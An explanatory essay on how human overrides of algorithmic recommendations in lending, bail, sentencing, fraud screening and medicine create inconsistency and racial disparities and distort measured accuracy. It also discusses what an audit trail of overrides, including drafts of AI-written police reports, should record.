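Like cases come out differently partly because people vary in how much they fear a visible mistake. McKay points out that in both lending and bail, only a lenient decision can produce such a mistake. Two loan officers who agree about an applicant's prospects can reach opposite decisions if one expects more trouble from a bad loan.

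Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that the use of risk assessments in Virginia sentencing varied widely, and that judges surveyed for the study were divided about whether they wanted such assessments.

### Changes over time

One person can also be inconsistent over time. If the second loan officer had overridden 2% of recommendations at the start of the year and 20% by the end, the annual rate might again be 11%, but an override would have been ten times as likely for an applicant in December as for an applicant in January.

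*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) tracked bail decisions in Kentucky before and after a 2011 state law. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020).

The effect on who left jail was smaller, because many defendants had already been paying their bail. According to Stevenson and Doleac's brief, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released by any means rose only from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-law level. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen to 100%.

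A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes in the same years. Kentucky replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, in the middle of the decline, and some judges will have left the bench. The figures show that a defendant's chances depended on the year of arrest, but they are weaker evidence that any particular judge began deciding cases differently.

In Virginia, too, judges appeared to use the risk scores less as the years passed. Stevenson and Doleac took this as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. The apparent decline runs against the common fear that people will rely on a system more as they get used to it, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say more long-term studies are needed.

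Decisions also shift over weeks and even hours for reasons unrelated to the defendant. Stevenson and Doleac's brief cites evidence that judges pass harsher sentences as re-election approaches. In Angelova and colleagues' bail study, an unrelated violent case had a similar effect on the weaker judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention signs of the gambler's fallacy, where some judges become more likely to decide the next case the other way after a run of decisions in one direction. Requiring a written reason wouldn't stop this, but a judge or loan officer would at least need to find something in the case that justified the decision.

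People may also be selective about when they mention the system. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges selectively invoked risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. They did so under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. If a judge cites a high score to support detention but ignores a low one without saying so, the transcript makes the judge appear to rely on the tool. An outsider would have to compare each score with the decision in that case to see that the judge relies on scores only when they support detention.

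### Differences between groups

Overrides can produce a gap between groups when the same person makes exceptions more readily for one group than for another. A gap can also arise without any such preference, if the staff who make more exceptions mostly serve one group.

Suppose the two loan officers work in different branches. The northern district has 500 applicants, of whom 400 go to the strict officer and 100 to the generous one. The southern district also has 500, with the split reversed. Each officer treats applicants from both districts the same way, but 28 northern applicants (5.6%) get an override, compared with 82 southern applicants (16.4%). If the districts differ in racial makeup, the bank has a racial gap in overrides that it won't find by examining either officer alone.

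Kentucky's racial gap arose largely in this second way. The March 2024 version of Albright's study treated the 2011 law as a natural experiment. Judges already knew each defendant's risk level before June 2011, and the scoring method did not change during the period studied. The law added a recommendation, which applied only to scores below 14. Albright measured how much more often judges granted release without money bail to people below that line after the law, then subtracted the change for people above it. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shift in judges' mood.

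In data covering 142,089 cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to receive it, although all of these defendants had the same recommendation.

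Albright then asked whether individual judges were treating Black and white defendants differently. When the analysis allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant, so most of it came from differences between judges. In over half of Kentucky's counties fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less, with the response about four points weaker for every 10-point increase in the Black share of a judge's defendants.

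The reason those judges held back is less clear. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political protection in racially mixed places if a released defendant reoffends. The pattern loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so it may reflect differences between urban and rural counties as much as race.

The tool itself would have produced some of the gap, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. If every judge had followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The actual difference was 9.3 points, so overrides almost tripled the disparity.

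Virginia's results were more mixed. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the tool's adoption, and found no evidence that it changed racial disparities across the state, though their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. They then identified the courts where the recommendation affected sentences most by comparing offenders just below the cut-off score with those just above it, who should be alike in everything except the recommendation. In these courts, Black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants' after the tool's adoption. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, but judges were also more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

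Age had a larger and more deliberate effect. Being under 30 added 13 points to a Virginia offender's score, more than the nine points for having been in adult custody five or more times. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to do so after the tool was adopted. Offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison relative to older offenders. The increase was 15 percentage points in the researchers' simulation of full compliance with the tool.

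### Why lenders worry about unexplained overrides

In American lending, a difference of this kind can be illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex and age. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), which federal regulators wrote for their examiners, describe the most relevant violation, disparate treatment, as treating applicants differently on one of these grounds. Examiners do not have to prove prejudice or conscious intent to discriminate.

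The warning signs listed in the procedures include a lack of clear guidance on when staff may override a credit score, files that do not document the reasons for an override, and a relatively high percentage of overrides. Examiners also compare individual files, paying particular attention to applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. An officer's willingness to make an exception matters most for these applicants.

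Suppose an examiner finds that the bank approved a white applicant with a score of 645 and declined a Black applicant with 648, when the cut-off was 660. If the approved applicant's file contains a note about a new job, with a payslip attached, the bank has an explanation that the examiner can test by checking whether the second applicant also had a new job and whether officers accepted the same reason from other Black applicants. If the file contains only the word "approved", the bank must rely on the officer's memory of a decision made perhaps a year earlier. A difference in treatment without a credible and legitimate explanation can support a finding of discrimination, even if the officer had a good reason.

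A written reason is only a partial defence, because the officer may have asked some applicants about a new job and not others.

Federal supervision has become narrower since 2009. In July 2025 the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact, where a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group without sufficient business justification, and the FDIC did much the same in August. The Act's ban on disparate treatment still applies in 2026. The two branches in the example above, where each officer treats everyone alike, would now attract less attention from these agencies than a single officer who makes exceptions mainly for white applicants. Without recorded reasons, though, a bank would struggle to show which situation it was in.

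### The case for letting people differ

An organisation could prevent this inconsistency by forbidding overrides. Every applicant with a score of 648 would then receive the same answer, but if that answer was wrong, it would be wrong for all of them.

Sahota (2026) argues in *AI Is a Stickler for the Rules, but Rules Don’t See Everything* that people apply a badly written rule unevenly, and their lapses and exceptions limit the damage, whereas an automated system will apply it a million times. Sahota imagines experienced fraud investigators who keep overriding the same type of alert. They may have learned from thousands of cases that a certain behaviour looks suspicious under the policy but is usually innocent, even though managers see the overrides as exceptions and the AI team sees them as distrust of the model. A company that removes the investigators' discretion for the sake of consistency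 loses that knowledge, and probably never finds out that it had it.

In the bank example, suppose that 50 of each officer's 500 applicants would repay reliably because of new jobs that the credit data have missed. The strict officer's 10 overrides include five of them, and the generous officer's 100 include 40. An order to follow the score would remove the tenfold difference between the officers, but it would also deny loans to these 45 good applicants. The order would prevent 65 other approvals too, some of which might have gone badly, so it might still save the bank money. The 45, however, would be treated equally only in the sense that the system's mistake would now affect them too.

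(Sahota's claim about machines fits a scorecard better than it fits a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. With such a system, even staff who accept every recommendation may treat like cases differently.)

The best evidence for this side comes from Allegheny County, whose call screeners were also better than chance at resisting faulty scores. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of the screeners' decisions and interviewed them. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it chose to investigate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners making the final decisions, the difference was 9 points. The screeners said they looked at a family's whole situation and allowed for what the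 tool could not take into account. The main result held when the researchers repeated the analysis with updated county data.

Allegheny County never let the algorithm decide alone, so the 20-point gap is hypothetical. A smaller gap also does not prove that the screeners investigated the right families. But the finding seriously undermines the assumption that the system is neutral and bias enters through discretion. Overrides widened the racial gap from 3.3 to 9.3 points in Kentucky but narrowed it from 20 to 9 in Allegheny. An organisation cannot know in advance which effect its own overrides will have.

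Virginia's treatment of young offenders supports the same side. The judges' departures from the tool followed a pattern, and in the journal version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret such patterns as a sign that judges had aims other than those built into the algorithm. Many people would agree that a 20-year-old deserves more leniency than a 40-year-old. Following the tool in every case would have made the judges less consistent with this long-standing principle of sentencing.

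### Which kind of consistency is worth having?

These objections refute the idea that everyone should follow the system, but they give much weaker support to informal overrides. If fraud investigators know that a certain alert is usually false, customers should benefit from that knowledge whichever investigator takes their case. If the knowledge isn't shared, customers whose cases go to a newcomer don't benefit. The Allegheny screeners may have corrected a bias in the tool on average, but that is little help to a family whose screener did not correct it.

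Officers therefore need to be consistent in the reasons they act on. Two cases are alike if they share all the facts that ought to matter, including facts the system has never seen. Two applicants who both score 648 are not alike if only one has just started a better job, but if both have, they are alike and should get the same answer from either officer. The bank could make this a rule, for example by allowing officers to approve an applicant slightly below the cut-off who has a payslip from a job too recent to appear in the credit data. Officers would still need judgement for cases that no rule anticipates, but they would have to give a reason that a colleague could apply to the next such applicant.

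On this view, equal override rates are a poor target. Two officers could each override 11% of recommendations, one for applicants with new jobs and the other for applicants with pleasant manners. Comparing their rates would miss this difference. An officer who handles most of the applicants with new jobs should also have a higher rate than one who handles few. A better test is to give both officers the same sample of files, without showing either what the other decided, and compare their reasons as well as their decisions.

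Shared reasons can still be bad ones. Officers who all marked down applicants from one neighbourhood would be consistent but discriminatory, and judges who all treat marriage as a sign of good character may share a prejudice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Virginia's judges departed from the tool in favour of offenders who were young, married or employed, and imposed longer sentences on Black offenders. A sentencing commission might endorse leniency for young offenders, debate it for married or employed ones, and condemn the longer sentences for Black offenders, but only once somebody has identified these patterns.

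Organisations sometimes decide that a fixed rule is better than individual discretion. Kentucky, for example, ran a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without requiring bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme reduced total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with no clear effect on new arrests. Because the state applied one policy to everyone eligible, people who disagree about whether the trade-off was worthwhile could at least argue about the same numbers.

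## What evidence is lost when an override is not recorded?

An organisation that keeps only its final decisions loses evidence about how well the system performs alone, how well its staff perform, why a particular case was decided as it was, and which kinds of case the system handles badly. The remaining figures may seem complete, but they tend to make the system look better than it is, because staff corrected some of its mistakes before anyone counted them.

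### A thousand flags

Suppose a bank's fraud system flags 1,000 payments in a month, of which 600 are fraudulent. Staff look at each flag first and close 200 without leaving a record. Of these, 180 are honest payments and 20 are fraudulent. Investigators then examine the other 800 and confirm fraud in 580.

An analyst wants to know the system's precision, meaning the share of its flags that are true. The files contain only the 800 flags that reached the investigators, of which 580 were true, so the analyst calculates a precision of 72.5%. The system actually raised 1,000 flags, of which 600 were true, so its precision is 60%. The analyst's figure is higher because staff screened out 200 flags before they reached the investigators, but the files don't show this.

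The bank then drops the first check, which seems to produce nothing, and lets the system send every flag straight to the investigators. Of the next 1,000 flags, 400 honest payments reach the investigators, compared with 220 before. Staff also used to let 20 frauds through, so total errors have risen from 240 to 400. Managers who compare the new 60% with last month's 72.5% will probably suspect that the model has deteriorated or that fraudsters have changed their methods. They may pay for a new model even though the old one is working as it always did.

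Missing records can also hide a decline in the system's performance. Suppose its precision falls to 50%, and staff respond by closing 318 of the 500 false flags along with 20 of the true ones. Investigators receive 662 flags and confirm 480, which is again 72.5%. The analyst's figure is unchanged, although the system is much worse and the staff are working much harder.

Without a record of overrides, the bank also cannot judge its staff. In the original month, they closed 45% of the false flags and only about 3% of the true ones, which was far better than the car buyers did in the GPT-5.1 experiment. A manager who knows only that staff spend hours looking at flags has no evidence to offer against a proposal to cut the team.

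The missing flags may also have had something in common. If 120 of the 180 honest payments were university fees sent abroad, an engineer who saw the closures would notice the cluster at once. But staff have learned to close false flags on fees without recording them, so an engineer who sorts the 800 surviving flags by type of payment will find few errors for the type the system handles worst.

Missing records also make individual complaints harder to investigate. If staff let a fraudulent payment through and the customer complains, the bank cannot establish whether the system flagged the payment, who closed the flag or why.

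### Outcomes that nobody observes

A log of the 200 closures would repair much of this damage, but the bank would still not know which were frauds, because investigators never examined them. This is another instance of the selective labels problem. The system's precision could be anywhere from 58%, if none were frauds, to 78%, if all were.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) is the standard treatment of the problem and uses bail as an example. An analyst testing a prediction tool can compare its forecasts with outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released. The judge did not choose them at random and may have noticed things about them that no database contains.

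Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, write X for the recorded facts, t(X) for the tool's prediction, Y* for the true outcome and D = 1 for cases whose outcome is visible. The analyst wants the error rate over everyone,

P(Y* ≠ t(X))

but as the number of cases grows, the measured error rate settles on

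P(Y* ≠ t(X) | D = 1)

which covers only the cases that people let through. The two can differ by any amount, in either direction.

An organisation sees outcomes only for cases that went through, such as approved loans. If decision-makers relied only on recorded facts, and every kind of case had some chance of going through, a statistician can reweight those cases to stand for the rest. Reweighting fails if decision-makers also relied on unrecorded facts, as when a loan officer approves an applicant with a score of 648 because of a new job but does not record the job. If the officer writes it down, the bank can adjust for it, so recording the reason has statistical as well as legal value.

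The share of cases with unknown outcomes can be large. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who reached hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody can know whether they would have regained consciousness with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or another fatal complication came first. Forecasts also matter most for these patients.

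*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) points out that accuracy measured on observed outcomes alone may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people who were denied bail would not have reoffended. An organisation can therefore publish a wrong accuracy figure in good faith, and technical documents that regulators require could repeat the error.

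### Strict and lenient reviewers

One partial remedy relies on differences between reviewers. When one judge jails a defendant, the court cannot observe how that defendant would have behaved if released, but another judge might have released them. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to build a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 while a strict one releases 80. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes the court knows, and removes the ten that the tool rates as riskiest. The analyst can then compare the misconduct rate among the remaining 80 with the rate among the strict judge's 80, without having to guess how any jailed defendant would have behaved.

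The comparison is fair only if the two judges see similar defendants. It also cannot show how the tool would perform at a release rate above 90%, because no judge has released that large a share of defendants.

Chen and colleagues work out what an analyst can learn from such differences more generally. Reviewers must differ in how readily they let cases through. The assignment of cases must be unrelated to anything unrecorded about them, and the choice of reviewer must affect what the organisation sees only through the reviewer's decision. Under these conditions the analyst can calculate limits for the true figure. An exact answer requires something more: the gap between strict and lenient reviewers must not be systematically wider for cases whose unrecorded facts point towards one outcome. When that holds, and Z stands for the reviewer, the probability that a case is a true one is

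Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

calculated among cases with the same recorded facts, with Y equal to 1 for a confirmed case.

The fraud flags show why the extra condition is demanding. Suppose two reviewers each receive 500 of the 1,000 flags at random. The first closes 50, and investigators confirm fraud in 295 of the remaining 450. The second closes 150, and investigators confirm fraud in 285 of the remaining 350. With two reviewers, the formula divides the difference in confirmed frauds by the difference in flags passed on, which gives 10/100, or a precision of 10% for the system. This cannot be right, because investigators have already confirmed fraud in 58% of all flags. The condition fails because the second reviewer closes the extra 100 flags for looking innocent.

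The 10% still suggests that nine in ten of the second reviewer's extra closures were correct, provided that reviewer passes on only flags that the first would also have passed on. The bank can estimate the system's precision only as a range. Among the first reviewer's 500 flags, at least 295 and at most 345 are frauds, so the precision is between 59% and 69%. Because flags were assigned at random, the same range applies to the second reviewer's flags, apart from chance variation. This range is half as wide as the 58% to 78% from the pooled log, and the bank obtained it just by recording who closed each flag.

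### Leaving some cases to chance

An organisation that can reopen cases has a simpler option. The bank could pick 50 of the 200 closed flags at random and send them for full investigation. If five prove to be frauds, the bank can estimate that 20 of the 200 were, which gives a precision of 60%, with a margin of about 1.5 points either way. This works if investigators can still establish whether a closed case was fraud, and if staff do not know in advance which closures the bank will check. Courts cannot do the same for bail, because they cannot go back and release a person whose case is over.

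Randomisation can also come before the decision. *Triage Score* (2026) sets out how to compare the person alone, the person with the system and the system alone when the decision-maker sees the system's recommendation in only a random subset of cases. Because the display is random, cases with and without a recommendation are comparable. But the system never decides alone in such a trial, so estimating how it would perform alone requires further assumptions. The main one is that, among cases with the same recorded facts and the same recommendation, the decision is unrelated to how the case would turn out. That assumption fails if the decision-maker has useful private information. The analysis also assumes that a recommendation in one case does not influence the decision in the next.

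Withholding recommendations also raises an ethical problem. The car-parts retailer in the earlier experiment risked only sales, but Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) observe in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that once doctors have made a tool part of their work, patients for whom it makes no recommendation may be at risk or may receive less than their share of care.

### Waiting for the outcome

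Sometimes the right answer becomes clear later without any investigation. A customer whose fraud the bank missed may complain weeks later, and a patient whose doctor rejected a recommendation will have a blood pressure reading within a month. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes a record with a field for such results, filled in after a set period, such as blood pressure at 30 days or hospital admission within 90. Waiting for the outcome works if it becomes known whichever way the decision went, and if the decision did not itself change it. In medicine, the decision often does change the outcome.

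Suppose a hospital model raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 40 of those deteriorations. Only 20 of the 100 patients now deteriorate, so the model's precision appears to be 20% when it is really 60%. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, when alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the measured precision was about 65% too low in relative terms, and the measured share of bad outcomes that the model caught was about 40% too low. More effective treatment makes the model look worse, so a hospital may abandon a model that is saving lives.

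Ansari and colleagues correct the figure by estimating how much the model changed outcomes:

true precision = observed precision − (effect of the model / share of patients with alerts)

In the example, the model lowered the rate of deterioration by 40 in 1,000, an effect of −0.04, and 10% of patients had alerts. The result is 0.20 + 0.04/0.10 = 0.60. To estimate the effect, the hospital must know whom its doctors treated before and after it installed the model, and how well the treatment works. It must also assume that the model affected doctors only through its alerts, and that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. It cannot test this second assumption.

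The distortion can also run the other way. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors stop treatment for that reason, the death appears to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients this way and still separate good outcomes from bad ones well. A hospital that relied on that separation to judge the model would see no reason to intervene.

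### Asking experts to fill the gap

Experts can estimate outcomes that will never be observed. In the cardiac arrest study, three to five specialists reviewed each uncertain patient and judged how likely recovery would have been with continued treatment. Shen and colleagues then checked prediction models against the known outcomes and, separately, against these estimates. Models that ranked the known patients about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for the uncertain ones, which the usual test would have missed. Bringing their own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes, so someone has to decide how much weight to give the estimates. They are still guesses, and specialists trained in the same tradition may all be too pessimistic.

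A version that takes less work uses past decisions instead of new reviews. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests that when many experts would consistently reject a certain kind of case, a model can learn from their agreement as if it were an observed outcome. That is reasonable if the agreement comes from expertise. A bank can learn from fraud staff who all close flags on university fees because they have checked hundreds of them. But if they all close flags on large round sums because a former supervisor told them to, the model will learn an unfounded rule. An organisation that never recorded the reasons has little evidence for telling which kind of agreement it has.

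### How the errors enter training data

Organisations often train the next version of a system on decisions that people made with the last one. If overrides are not recorded, people's corrections appear in the training data as the system's own decisions. In the fraud example, the bank's records show the 200 closed payments as ordinary payments that nobody questioned. The label "honest" is correct for 180 of them, though it looks as if the old system passed them without help. The other 20 are frauds wrongly labelled as honest, and a model trained on them will learn to ignore frauds of that type.

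Edited text creates the same confusion. If the university security centre had kept only its filed reports, those in which analysts struck out the assistant's proposed action would look like cases where it had proposed nothing, and a developer could conclude that the assistant was suitably cautious. False inputs also distort the record. At the European bank, an officer understated an applicant's debts and the bank kept the false figure on file, so a later model would learn from an inaccurate description of the applicant.

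Even accurate records mislead if they leave out what people did in response to a score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when an organisation refits a risk score on data from a period when staff were already acting on it. For example, a score might identify patients of a certain type as high-risk, leading doctors to treat them, and most might recover. A new score fitted to those recoveries would rate the next such patient as low-risk, and doctors who trusted it would withhold the treatment that produced the recoveries. Liley and colleagues showed that repeated updates of this kind can make results worse even while the fitting method improves.

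*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated related problems in hospitals, including retraining a model after use and adding a second model on top of the first. Vaid, who worked on the study, told Mount Sinai that health systems should promptly start tracking which individuals a model's predictions had affected. The advice predates the current generation of systems, but a newer model fitted to the same incomplete history would have the same gap.

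Systems that generate text or labels can also be retrained on data that include their own past outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that this can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases, in tasks including image classification and language modelling. To limit this amplification, a firm needs to know which parts of its files came from the model and which from its staff.

A count of rejections can mislead if the reasons are not recorded. *Learning from Disagreement* gives a hypothetical example in which 35 of 50 primary care doctors decline to start a heart failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it. A system that learned from the rejections alone would stop recommending the drug, although the recommendation was right and the doctors needed help following it. An organisation with 35 unexplained refusals could not rule out that the same thing had happened.

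### Police reports without their drafts

Police departments in the United States use Axon's Draft One, a language model tool that writes police reports from body camera audio. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies the text into the department's system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found in July 2025 that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. No log showed which words came from the model and which from the officer.

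Suppose a police report says that a suspect made a threatening gesture. Draft One processes only sound, so either the officer added the gesture from memory or the model inferred it from what people said. The first draft would show which happened, but if it was not kept, a court has only the officer's recollection. Without first drafts, a supervisor also cannot tell whether officers are correcting the drafts or signing them unread, or whether the model keeps making the same mistake.

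Some departments could not identify which reports were created with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months, because it required a one-sentence disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name. The disclosure showed that officers had used the tool, but not what they had changed.

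A senior product manager at Axon told a roundtable, "We don't store the original draft and that's by design," explaining that the company did not want to create more disclosure problems for its customers and for attorneys' offices. Kaan Esendemir told People Managing People that companies' failure to capture overrides is generally "mostly a design decision".

In *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defends Draft One by saying that police have traditionally kept only the final report and that a permanent audit trail records each use of the tool. The comparison with older practice is weak because both versions come from one witness when an officer rewrites their own paragraph, whereas a Draft One report mixes a witness's words with those of software that had no part in the events. The audit trail shows that an officer requested a draft and signed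 the statement, but it cannot show whether the officer disagreed with any of it.

EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, and its article describes no trial whose outcome depended on a missing draft. But Axon itself confirmed the article's central fact, and the departments' replies show the practical result. Police were still adopting the product in October 2026, when Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) described short-staffed departments using it to save time on paperwork.

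## What should an audit trail of overrides contain?

An audit trail of overrides should show someone who was not present what the system recommended, what the person decided, who that person was and why they disagreed. It must also cover the recommendations that people accepted. Software can record most of this automatically, but the reason for an override is harder to capture because only the decision-maker knows it. Studies in hospitals have found that many recorded reasons are vague, meaningless or inconsistent with what the doctor did next.

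### A complete record

The table below is a full record, with invented details, for the loan applicant with a score of 648. The bank added the outcome a year after the decision.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 11873, personal loan of $12,000 over 36 months | Which decision the record concerns |
| System version | Scorecard 4.2, cut-off 660, credit policy of July 2025 | Which model and settings produced the recommendation |
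| Inputs shown | Income $41,000, debts $9,200, from credit data of 31 August 2025; no earlier attempts | What the officer could see, and whether anyone had changed it |
| Recommendation and confidence | Decline; score 648; estimated chance of default 8% | What the officer departed from, and how close the case was |
| Opened and decided | 14 October 2025, 10:14 and 10:31 | Whether the officer opened the recommendation before deciding |
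| Decision taken | Approved in full at the standard rate | How far the decision departed from the recommendation |
| Person and authority | Officer 217; may approve scores of 640 to 659 with proof of income | Who made the decision, and whether the rules allowed it |
| Reason code | Income newer than the system's data | Which other overrides resemble this one |
| Free text | "Started new job on 22 September at $52,000. Payslip of 10 October attached." | Which facts a colleague could check |
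| Later outcome | 14 October 2026: all 12 payments made on time | How the decision turned out |

Apart from making the decision, the officer only had to pick a code, type two short sentences and attach a payslip.

The version field should cover the bank's own settings as well as the vendor's software, because if the bank lowered the cut-off to 640, the same approval would agree with the system's recommendation instead of overriding it. The record should also store the inputs as they appeared on the officer's screen that morning. If it only links to the customer database, an auditor may find the updated salary of $52,000 there and wonder why the system scored the applicant so low.

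The audit trail should also include earlier attempts. At the European bank where officers altered the debts recorded for applicants until the rating passed, it would have exposed the practice in the official files. For a language model, the equivalent is the text the person typed, the documents the model retrieved and every draft it produced, including discarded ones.

The opening and decision times show how long the file was open, which may be much longer than the officer spent thinking about it. They are more useful for spotting decisions made before anyone looked at the recommendation.

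The record also needs to separate the system's reasons from the person's. The score of 648 was based on income and debts, while the officer acted on a payslip. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes a comment, filed in October 2026 on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions, in which a researcher draws this distinction and asks for records, made at the time of the decision, of what a human decision-maker actually considered. Colorado has not adopted the proposal, but it identifies a gap in many logs. When an officer accepts a recommendation, the file often contains the system's explanation but nothing about what the officer looked at.

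### Why accepted recommendations belong in the log

An audit trail should record acceptances as well as overrides. An officer who logs 40 overrides has an override rate of 10% after handling 400 recommendations, but only 2% after handling 2,000, and the bank can't tell which from a log of overrides alone. The bank also needs to follow up both overrides and acceptances to tell whether overrides turn out better. Logging an acceptance takes the officer no extra work, since the software already has every field except a reason.

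The first click may not show whether someone accepted a recommendation. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined medication alerts from August 2019 to June 2020 in the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital. They sampled 382 alerts, 200 logged as overridden and 182 as not. They then read the patients' records and found that many doctors had withdrawn a prescription after an alert but issued an identical one within 48 hours. With these cases counted, doctors had overridden 355 of the 382 alerts, including at least 155 of the 182 logged as not overridden.

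The researchers had chosen alerts that doctors often overrode, so the error may be smaller elsewhere. The doctors also had good reason to reject the alerts, since the reviewers judged only 7% of them clinically relevant. But a manager relying on the log would have thought doctors were heeding warnings they had rejected. An audit trail therefore has to follow each case for a while after the first response. Two days suited an emergency department, but a bank might need to watch for a second application a month later.

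### Storing the original, the change and the reason

Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for logging work that people share with AI agents. Brightbeam AI, where all three work, published the current draft, version 0.2, in June 2026. Under CHAP, a reviewer who receives an agent's draft can approve it, reject it, override it, abstain or pass it to someone else. Each response has its own type of entry, so the log distinguishes a reviewer who abstained from one who never answered.

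One of the protocol's examples concerns a customer whose order arrived broken. An agent drafts a reply. The reviewer replaces one paragraph with a warmer one and adds another saying that a goodwill credit has been requested. The override record contains:

- a code that identifies the original draft
- a list of the edits, each with its position and new wording
- the final reply
- the reviewer's name and the time
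- a written reason, that the tone was "too procedural for an eight-year customer with repeated failures"
- short tags for later analysis, and the company policies that apply.

The code for the original draft is a hash, a short string computed from the text. The hash can confirm that a copy of the draft is the right one, but nobody can recreate the draft from it. A company therefore has to keep the draft as well as the hash, or it would be little better off than the police departments using Draft One.

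CHAP also has an optional flag, intent_preserved, which records whether the person refined the agent's decision or replaced it. In another example, a law firm's partner changes the liability cap in a contract from 12 months of fees to 24. The edit is tiny, but the flag is set to "false" because the partner made a different decision. Shahid and colleagues argue that the two kinds of override call for different repairs. If reviewers mostly refine the agent's decisions, it is reaching the right ones but expressing them badly, whereas frequent replacement means its judgement is at fault.

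This flag would have helped at the university security centre, where researchers had to compare drafts and final reports by hand to find the reversals. With the flag, they could have just counted them, provided that the analysts had set it correctly.

They might not, because CHAP leaves the meaning of the flag to its users. In the broken-order example the flag is "true", although the reviewer added a request for credit that the agent had not proposed. A finance manager could reasonably call that a new decision. An organisation that adopts the flag needs a firmer rule, such as counting any change to an amount, an action or the person affected as a replacement. Software could then check many of the flags.

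To prevent missing entries, the protocol requires the logging software to save each change of status and its record together, or save neither. A task therefore cannot become "approved" without an entry showing who approved it. Two working versions of this software exist, but there is less evidence that people will use it well. The examples are illustrations, and Shahid and colleagues list trials in real organisations among the work still to do. They also warn that structured review could overburden reviewers or encourage them to approve mechanically.

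### Recording an override in one or two clicks

Written reasons are a lot to ask of a doctor who handles dozens of recommendations an hour. *Learning from Disagreement*, published in April 2026 by staff of the health company Altitude, holds that even ten seconds of form-filling for each would be intolerable. Its design therefore relies on one or two clicks and collects the rest automatically. Each record has seven parts:

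(s, r, δ, a, k, c, o)

Here s is the patient's condition, r is the recommendation, δ is the doctor's response (accept, modify or reject), a is the action taken, k is the doctor, c is the clinic's payment contract, and o is the later outcome.

Doctors modify a prescription by changing the drug, dose, route or frequency in separate boxes, so the software can compare the new order with the recommended one. After a rejection, the software searches for the doctor's next relevant action on the same patient. For example, if the system recommends starting a heart failure drug and the doctor instead refers the patient to a cardiologist, the record links the rejection to the referral, and an analyst can see what the doctor preferred without asking.

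The design requires a lasting link between the record and the patient's later data so that the outcome can be filled in. That data may be missing for patients who change insurers or go to another hospital. An empty outcome field should therefore read "unknown". Otherwise, an analyst may mistake the absence of a recorded admission for a sign of good health.

Few other audit trail designs would include the payment contract. A clinic that earns a fee for every visit has a reason to refer patients regardless of the quality of the recommendation. Similarly, a bank's log would be easier to interpret if it included the loan officers' bonus scheme.

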